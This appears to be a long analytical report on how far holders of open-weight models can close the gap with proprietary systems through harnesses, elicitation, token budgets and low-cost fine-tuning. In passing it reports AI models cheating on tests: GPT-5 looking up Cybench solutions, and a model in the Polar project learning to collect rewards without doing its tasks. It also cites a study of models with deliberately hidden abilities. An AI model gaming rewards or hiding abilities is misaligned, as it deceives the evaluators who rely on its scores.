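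Much of a commercial harness's value also seems easy to rebuild. Hu and colleagues added tools, planning, skill files and a few specialised helper agents to mini-SWE-agent. On the test of rebuilding programs, their version scored 50.3 with Qwen3.7-Max, compared with 42.9 for the original, 51.7 for OpenCode and 52.3 for Claude Code. A further year of engineering may not add much either. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, where it solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks at less than half the cost of the current release, in which it solved 35 or 36.

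People with open weights can also use some proprietary harnesses. Liu and Han ran open-weight models in Claude Code, as did Hu and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' tests, K3 did best with the agent they had assembled from openJiuwen, which beat three other free harnesses on all three sets of tasks by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

A proprietary harness gives the company that owns it an advantage of perhaps two points on bug fixing, and possibly none. Someone using open weights loses more by choosing a poor free harness, or by missing a setting such as OpenCode's response limit, than by lacking a proprietary one. These experiments tested only publicly available harnesses, on tasks that one agent can finish in hours. Labs also have internal harnesses, some of which coordinate many agents on much longer projects, and no outsider has compared those with free alternatives.

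## Elicitation studies: how much more a skilled team gets from the same weights

Harness experiments usually test each harness as its maker ships it. An experienced team would also read the records of failed runs, work out what went wrong, and change the instructions, tools or settings until the model stopped failing for avoidable reasons. This work is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would have reached with better elicitation. Nobody knows the best possible set-up for a model, so researchers can only measure the gap to the best one they have found, and the full gap may be larger.

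### What the work consists of

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the main techniques. A team can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and choose the best. It can also put the model in a harness that lets it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and admits that its methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a small pilot, and report what failed as well as what worked.

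Much of the skill in elicitation is reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. The testing organisation METR checked runs with surprisingly low scores and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers for containing a stray space or line break. Transcripts also reveal successes that came from cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and found three cases on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online.

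Elicitation need not take a huge amount of work. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original study and did less for the others, according to Starace. A small company could spare that much time, but it might not have an engineer who knew what to look for.

In at least one experiment, fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen examples) was the most dependable technique. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) used models with deliberately hidden abilities, so they knew what a good method should find. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. Anyone with open weights can fine-tune them, whereas customers of a closed model can do so only if its developer offers the service.

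### Compute-equivalent gain

A better prompt might add five points on a mathematics test while a web browser adds ten on a test of general knowledge, and it isn't obvious which is the bigger improvement. To measure such enhancements in a common unit, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared each one with the improvement from training the model with more compute.

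Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a test, and the same model with an enhancement scores *p\**. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*, where *C′* is the estimated training compute needed to score *p\** without the enhancement.

If each tenfold increase in training compute adds *s* points, and the enhancement adds *g* points, the formula becomes

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*g*/*s*).

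If ten times the training compute adds 10 points on a test, an enhancement that adds 7 points is equivalent to about 5 times the compute (10^0.7). If ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same 7-point gain is equivalent to about 3,000 times the compute. A large multiplier can therefore mean either that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training does little for that skill.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than experiments of their own, and often could give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

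They sorted the enhancements into five kinds. The examples below show how differently the costs fall.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
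| Harness | An agent that divides up tasks and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing a solution | Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

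Most of the enhancements improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than fivefold would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The paper put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest methods, at less than 0.01%, would cost under $5,000. These figures exclude engineers' time. The evidence was weakest for harnesses, since two of the three examples had too little data for any estimate.

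Davidson and colleagues' main caution was that an enhancement usually helps with one kind of task, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. Toolformer was as good as a model trained with 20 times the compute only on questions where its tools helped. They also didn't know how far gains add up when a team combines several enhancements.

Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools before release, so published weights already include much of what counted as an enhancement in 2023. A newcomer gets these gains with the weights but can't add them a second time. In bug fixing, for example, Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. With the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, Liu and Han found a difference of only about two points between a minimal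 harness and Claude Code. The older finding of large gains seems to hold up better on tasks that strong models still often fail, though much of the gain now comes from spending more on each task.

### More tokens and more attempts

Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised that limit for six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The harness was deliberately simple, a loop of reasoning and tool calls that replaced old history with a summary when it grew too long. In one set of runs, the agent could submit an answer, learn whether it was right, and try again. In a second set, it could resubmit but got no feedback. Each model tried each task five times in each condition.

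The table shows how many points the higher limit added compared with the top of the range that published tests normally use. The last column shows how many points the agents gained between their first submission and their best. The gains in the two columns overlap, since later submissions also use more tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual limit → new limit (tokens) | Gain from higher limit | Gain from resubmitting |
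|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (bug fixing) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

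The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The software gains were small because the limits at the top of the range were already generous. Some published Terminal-Bench tests stop below a million tokens, and a tester using such a limit would miss much more.

Resubmitting helped everywhere, but the scores count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right. That is fair when there is a way to check answers, such as a programmer's own tests, but a hospital asking for advice on a patient has no such check. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

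Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens agents need for a task with the time it takes a skilled person. In software and hacking tasks, a minute of human work corresponds to thousands of tokens, an hour to millions, and a week to billions. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million let the strongest models reliably do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about two.

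Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens, mainly by solving problems that older ones never solved. So the elicitation gap can widen as models improve, if testers keep their old token limits. But none of the twelve models in McFadyen and colleagues' paper had open weights, and an open model might gain less from the same budget.

This part of the gap is mostly a matter of money. The technique is publicly known, and a holder can raise a token limit by changing one setting, but a less resourced holder may not be able to pay for the extra tokens. The score at the low end of the curve then best describes what that holder can get from the model. One run of the full Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark took 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with the smaller Sonnet 5, according to the benchmark's leaderboard. Grants from several AI companies helped pay for these runs.

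### An outside team against the developers' products

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether developers' own products beat an outsider's harness by a wide margin, as they should if skill at elicitation belongs mainly to developers. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, the model advises itself, proposes several actions and rates them, and the harness then carries out the best. METR had not tuned either harness to a particular company's models.

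METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. To see how far chance could explain the differences, it resampled its data at random many times and recalculated the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One possible reason, judging by the transcripts, is that Claude Code and Codex are built for a person who checks in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report offering further help, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result hardly changed. METR thinks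 small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, might make the products moderately better.

METR, a practised outside team, used general-purpose harnesses to match two leading companies' public products. This suggests that getting good results from a model depends more on practice than on owning it. However, the comparison covers only two models from 2025, and companies can do things with their own closed models that METR can't, including fine-tuning them for a particular test.

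### Government testers and open weights

Open weights let outside testers run a model themselves, but also make them responsible for setting it up correctly. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, which Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on servers it rented. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one of science questions and one of competition mathematics, and got matching results.

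A prompt on Z.ai's page for GLM-5.2 raised the model's scores on the mathematics benchmarks by 5% to 10%. It asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. Without it, the model did worse on problems it could solve. CAISI found the prompt by reading the documentation carefully, and a small holder of the weights could do the same. But someone who skipped that page would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

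CAISI's two checks used questions that a model answers without tools, so they could catch a badly configured server but not a poor agent set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model works as an agent, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit. When an open model scores below its reputation, part of the shortfall may therefore be due to the tester's set-up.

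The shortfall was larger on PortBench, a private CAISI test that developers could not have trained for. It asks agents to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. CAISI did not run the test in several harnesses, so it is hard to know how much GLM-5.2's score would have improved with better elicitation.

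Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same two models about level with closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. CAISI and AISI are well-staffed public bodies, and a town council or a small clinic would probably get less from the same weights.

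When Kimi K3 came out, even AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on it because of how they had to host it.

### Faulty tests and unequal machines

A team doing elicitation keeps the changes that raise its scores, so it may keep the wrong ones if the test environment is unreliable. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard.

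Each task on the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's test system shut down any environment that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allows brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Errors unrelated to the model occurred in 5.8% of attempts under strict enforcement and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit.

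Most of the increase came after the limit exceeded three times the recommended amount. Up to that point, extra resources mainly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond it, agents could use approaches that were impossible before. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages, which used up the memory before they had started on the problem. A model that wrote the mathematics out in plain code would not have run out of memory. The memory limit therefore affects which model looks better. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic tested only its own models.

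Segato advises scepticism about leaderboard leads below three points unless the test conditions match. Variation between reruns is another reason for caution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that some of this variation remained even when they set the model to choose the most likely token every time.

The tasks can be faulty too. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark came out, and eight gave agents too few resources for at least one valid solution. In another, the instructions specified one kind of database query and the tests checked for a different one. The largest improvement from the repairs alone was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Z.ai's own corrected version of the benchmark contributed to 11 of the repairs.

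OpenAI found worse problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents investigated each one under a researcher's supervision, and five experienced engineers each reviewed all 286 separately. The agents' process marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249.

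### What a small holder loses without good tests

Few small organisations could pay for 1,430 expert reviews, but they don't need to if someone else publishes the corrected benchmark, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro. Much of the method is also free. AISI has published its elicitation checklist and Inspect, the toolkit that METR, CAISI and Starace used for their tests. In June 2026 it also began releasing parts of its other evaluation software. Guidance for outside testers from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes a section on elicitation.

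A hospital can use a public benchmark to check whether it has installed a model correctly, as CAISI did when it repeated Z.ai's tests. To judge how well an agent sorts its referral letters, the hospital needs many marked examples of its own. If an agent sorts 90 of 100 marked letters correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%, so the hospital might miss a prompt change that was really worth five points, like the one for GLM-5.2. With 1,000 marked letters and the same 90% score, the range would shrink to about 88% to 92%.

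Without such a test set, the hospital learns about problems from complaints. Anthropic describes teams in this position as "flying blind", unable to tell a real decline from chance or to try out a change before it reaches users. Claude Code began without formal tests, relying on feedback from employees and customers. Anthropic later added tests, first for narrow matters such as concise writing and accurate file edits, then for broader habits such as overcomplicating solutions. A small organization holding the weights could start the same way, but it would have far fewer users to report problems.

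## Training experiments: fine-tuning open weights on a small budget

Someone who holds a model's weights can alter them by fine-tuning, whereas better prompts, settings and harnesses leave them unchanged. The hospital could train a model on referral letters its staff have already sorted, and the programmer could train one on her own project's code. Both would need good examples, enough chips, and a training method that works on a small scale.

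### Training a correction instead of the whole model

A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A typical matrix *W* might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by *W* to get a new list. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in *W*. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps *W* fixed and trains a small correction to it:

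*W′* = *W* + γ*BA*

Matrix *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and the constant γ sets the size of the correction. Each matrix holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Engineers call the width of 16 the rank, and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

Training works like this:

1. The software fills *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros. Their product is zero, so the model starts out unchanged.
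2. It runs a training example. At each matrix it computes *Wx* as usual. It also multiplies *x* by *A*, which gives 16 numbers, and multiplies those by *B*, which gives 4,096 again. Then it adds the scaled result to *Wx*.
3. It compares the model's prediction with the example and works out how changing each number in *A* and *B* would reduce the error.
4. It adjusts *A* and *B* slightly and moves on to the next example.

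The finished pair of matrices is called an adapter. A server can keep one copy of the original weights in memory with many adapters, so the hospital could use one adapter for referral letters and another for appointment requests.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. For a matrix with *N* rows and columns and an adapter of rank *R*, full fine-tuning takes 3*N*² multiplications per token and LoRA takes 2*N*² + 6*NR*. In the example above, that is 50.3 million for full fine-tuning and 33.9 million for LoRA.

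The saving in memory is larger. Running a model usually takes two bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning can take about 16 bytes, because the software stores a more precise copy of each weight, the direction to change it and two running averages. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 gigabytes to run and 128 gigabytes to fine-tune in full. With LoRA at rank 16, a model of that size has about 44 million trainable numbers, which add less than one gigabyte to the original 16.

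QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, also shrinks the fixed weights by quantisation, which means rounding numbers to a small set of allowed values so that they take fewer bits to store. It stores each fixed weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and keeps *A* and *B* precise enough for training to make small adjustments. The 8-billion-weight model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4, and one with 32 billion weights shrinks from 64 to 16, which fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card with some room for the working data. Rounding reduces accuracy slightly, and converting the numbers back during each calculation slows training.

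### When a small correction is enough

Thinking Machines compared LoRA, at ranks from 1 to 512, with full fine-tuning on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On datasets of typical post-training size, LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and performed as well in the end, under two conditions.

One is that engineers apply LoRA to all the model's layers. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Many earlier projects applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which gave worse results even with the same number of trainable parameters.

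The other condition is that the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the dataset. Learning slowed when a dataset exceeded that capacity, so LoRA is a poor way to teach a model a very large body of new text.

Reinforcement learning needs surprisingly few trainable parameters. Each attempt at a problem ends in success or failure, which is about one bit of information. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it had at most 320,000 bits to learn. Even a rank-1 adapter for that model had about 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning.

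The best learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. LoRA also did worse when each step averaged over a large batch of examples. Someone who copied the settings from a full fine-tuning run might conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Hugging Face's guide of the same title, *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce the results with a free training library, so this know-how is now public.

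The experiments didn't cover agents. The supervised tests measured how well a model predicted text, and the reinforcement-learning tests used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.

### The stages of an open recipe

For several years, developers post-trained models in two stages. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published a full recipe with its data, its code and the experiments that failed. It also added a third stage, which has since become standard:

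1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
2. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and learns to make the better one more likely.
3. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, it attempts problems many times and a program checks each answer.

A common method for the third stage, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Each attempt receives

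advantage = (its result − the average result) / standard deviation,

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A less resourced holder therefore needs an automatic checker and a stock of problems that the model solves some of the time.

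*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at Ai2, 2025) applies the same three stages to a model with 32 billion weights and reports gains from each. The whole project, including the first training run, took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, or up to $440,000, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. A later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, was trained with reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, adding about $226,000. It scored 80.6% on the 2024 questions of AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, nearly the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, but trailed that model by about ten points on graduate-level science questions.

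Most small organisations cannot spend $600,000 on post-training, but they can train Ai2's model further on their own tasks because Ai2 published it with its data and code.

### Cheap recipes for coding agents

Agents are harder to train than chatbots because each training example is a long record of a model working in a harness. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a small team to produce such records cheaply. Three researchers, also at Ai2, developed the method with 32 GPUs.

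Most earlier methods planted bugs in a project and used its tests to check the repairs. SERA needs no tests. A strong "teacher" model receives a vague instruction, such as that there is some kind of bug related to a randomly chosen function. It changes the code, then writes up the change as a request. In a second session it sees only the request and tries to make the same change. The software compares the two versions line by line:

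overlap = lines of the first change that reappear in the second / all lines of the first change.

If the first change had ten lines and the second contains six of them, the overlap is 0.6. A team can keep only the records above a threshold such as 0.5. At the scale the researchers tested, stricter checking made almost no difference to the trained model, because it can learn how to search a project and turn a request into code even from an imperfect repair.

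Generating the data and training a model with 32 billion weights took 40 GPU-days and cost about $2,000. The model solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same level by reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much.

For about $1,300, Shen and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 records from one project, the web framework Django. It then matched or exceeded its teacher on that project, while a model trained on twice as many general records did not. The researchers predict that any team could build a small model that beats the leading closed systems on its own code. The experiment only partly supports this prediction, because it compared the model with its teacher rather than with the best closed models. Django's code is also public, so the original model had probably seen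 much of it before this training.

Given K3's scores in the harness tests, the programmer would probably fix more bugs by renting it than by training a model like this. Training makes more sense if her code cannot leave her premises, or if she wants a cheap model for thousands of similar tasks.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning recipe for command-line agents. The recipe generates practice tasks cheaply and rewards only the final outcome. A model with 9 billion weights trained this way scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best result for its size. The data, models and code are public.

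Free software is also removing some of the engineering work. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Nvidia that sits between a harness and a model and records all their traffic, so a team can train a model in an existing harness without rewriting the harness. In a demonstration, the system collected 504 successful bug fixes from 1,638 attempts using about 64 chip-hours, which would cost about $130 at the price Ettinger and colleagues used.

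The project also shows how much skill such work takes. An agent session contains dozens of calls to the model. When the researchers treated each call as a separate training example, three training steps took 189.5 minutes, and the model learned to collect rewards without properly doing the tasks. When they joined each session's calls into longer examples, three steps took 35.2 minutes. The code is public, so others don't have to rediscover this.

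### Models that fit only one harness

A model trained on records from one harness learns that harness's habits along with the skill. Most public collections of coding-agent records came from the free harness OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) took models trained on these records and tested them in other harnesses. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by three trained models and by the models they were fine-tuned from.

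| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Nex-N1, trained from it | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model's score fell 29 points from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score fell 44 points in OpenCode, which could not parse the format of the model's tool calls. Nex-N1 did poorly in two harnesses even though its developers had trained it on records in several formats.

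These losses look less severe next to the untrained models, which also did badly in mini-SWE-agent. The Nebius model still scored 6 points higher there than before training. Including SERA's model, which Thangarajah and colleagues also tested, training helped in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and harness outside OpenHands, all except SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The gains from training on one harness's records usually carry over in part to other harnesses, but a holder who ignores the harness can lose most of them. The trained models' OpenHands scores are their developers' published figures, so different test conditions may explain part of each drop.

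Thangarajah and colleagues think the models had learned one harness's way of planning. They trained another Qwen model on 576 successful Claude Code sessions that each began with a written plan. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode it rose only from 46.0% to 47.6%, which could be chance. Without this training, the same model reached 57.8% in Claude Code when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, wrote the plan. For an occasional hard task, having a stronger model write the plan may be better value than training.

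Xu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four harnesses, using the same 293 tasks each time.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues cite this range as evidence that the value of training depends on the harness. However, the largest gain mostly made up for a poor match between the Qwen model and Codex, a harness unfamiliar to it. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than it had in Qwen Code without training. A holder in this position should switch to a suitable free harness before paying for training.

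Training can also make a model worse in harnesses it wasn't trained for. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of a bug-fixing benchmark in mini-SWE-agent before supervised training and 24.7% after. The trained model solved 35.0% in the harness that the researchers had developed along with it. Most of the difference came from tasks on which the agent stopped without changing any code.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers a theory of why this happens. A harness sets a ceiling on the score any model could reach in it, and a model falls short of that ceiling when it uses the harness imperfectly. In one web-browsing experiment, a new harness let the model issue several clicks at once. The ceiling rose slightly, but before the model was trained in the new harness, its shortfall grew by about ten times as much, so its score fell. After that training, it scored higher than it originally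 had in the old harness. Tests that swap harnesses without retraining the model, like most of those in earlier sections, can therefore underrate a good but unfamiliar harness.

One remedy is to train a model in many harnesses at once. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, using a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and four harnesses. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by less than one point on average, which could be due to chance, and brought no clear gain in a fifth harness that was not used in training. The choice of harness changed the score by 7.1 points. The model solved only about 2% of the tasks in its worst harness and 9% in its best, so a stronger model might learn more from the same training.

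Moonshot also varied the harness when it trained K3, according to Le and colleagues. That may help explain why K3's scores in three free harnesses differed by at most 1.7 points in tests by Dan and colleagues. If so, people who download the weights benefit from expensive training that they could not have done themselves.

### When to stop improving the harness and start training

A holder with a small budget has to choose between improving the harness and training the model. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, studied this choice with two Qwen models, of 4 and 9 billion weights, on a benchmark of travel-planning tasks. A program scores each plan from 0 to 1, and an agent that never delivers a plan gets 0. The average score is therefore

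score = share of tasks with a delivered plan × average quality of the delivered plans.

They first improved the harness automatically. In each round, Kimi K3 read records of the agent's runs and proposed two changes to the instructions, tools or rules. The researchers tested both on 48 tasks, four times each, and kept the better one if it passed their checks. K3 has open weights, so this partly fills a gap in Qian and colleagues' study, where only closed models wrote the harnesses.

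With the smaller model, the share of delivered plans rose from 59% to 88% and their average quality from 0.27 to 0.33, so the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Most of the gain came from getting the agent to finish more often. A harness that only increased delivery could never raise the score above the average quality of the plans the model already wrote. The larger model delivered 97% of its plans from the start, so it was already close to that limit.

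The researchers then trained LoRA adapters on the models' own best runs in the improved harness, 82 runs for the smaller model and 98 for the larger one. The table shows the scores on 72 tasks that were not used in development. Differences below about 0.035 could be due to chance.

| Model | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, untrained | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 4 billion weights, with adapter | 0.29 | 0.38 |
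| 9 billion weights, untrained | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 9 billion weights, with adapter | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Training improved the smaller model beyond the gains from changing the harness, while for the larger model either method alone was enough. In the original harness, 28% of the larger model's runs ended in a poor plan with no other sign of trouble, and the adapter cut that share to 5%. Changing the harness had not reduced these failures. As a check, the team trained an adapter on the same runs with the answers shuffled, and it scored well below the untrained model.

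Tian and colleagues therefore recommend improving the harness when an agent gets stuck in loops, runs out of steps or never delivers an answer, and training the model when the agent finishes but its answers are poor. The hospital could apply this rule by counting how many referral letters its agent leaves unsorted and how many it sorts wrongly.

The rule has exceptions. Three other models that planned very poorly gained nothing from a better harness, and the team didn't try training them. On a second benchmark, which used web tasks, the improved harness raised the score on new tasks from 0.26 to 0.34, but training added nothing. Much of that gain came from showing the model two recent web pages instead of one, and training could not replace information that the model no longer saw.

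The study also only partly supports Thinking Machines' advice to apply LoRA to every layer. With 82 runs, the smaller model did better with an adapter on its attention layers alone. The advice held with a larger set of runs, where full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about 0.04. The study covered only small models on one kind of planning task, so anyone using open weights would have to test which set-up suits their own data.

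### How Cursor built Composer from open weights

The strongest result by a company that did not train its own model from scratch is Composer, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The company started from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, March 2026).

Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of text that was mostly code. LoRA is least suited to this kind of training, and Cursor adjusted all the weights. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated its customers' work, such as building features and fixing bugs, in the same harness that its customers use. The training rewarded working code and clear style, and penalised wasted steps. When the history grew too long for the context window, the model summarised it. Training rewarded the summaries that led to success, so the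 model learned what to keep.

The table compares Composer 2 with its starting point and two closed models of the time. CursorBench is Cursor's private test, built from its own engineers' coding sessions.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

Cursor measured these scores in its own harness, except Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which it took from the Claude Code result on the public leaderboard. Anthropic reported a higher Terminal-Bench score of 65.4 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI reported a higher one of 75.1 for GPT-5.4, both above Composer 2's. On a public bug-fixing test in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on the same test in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot had reported 73.0. The training therefore helped most on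 the work Cursor had trained for, and some of the gain may have come from teaching the model to use Cursor's harness.

Independent tests of the next version support the main result. Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks and gave it written corrections during training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The average cost per task was $0.44 for Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting.

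Anyone could have downloaded the weights that Cursor started from. But a small holder would lack most of what came next:

- **Chips.** The training run used Nvidia's B300s and spread over three regions of the world. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, full fine-tuning takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. Cursor did not publish the cost.
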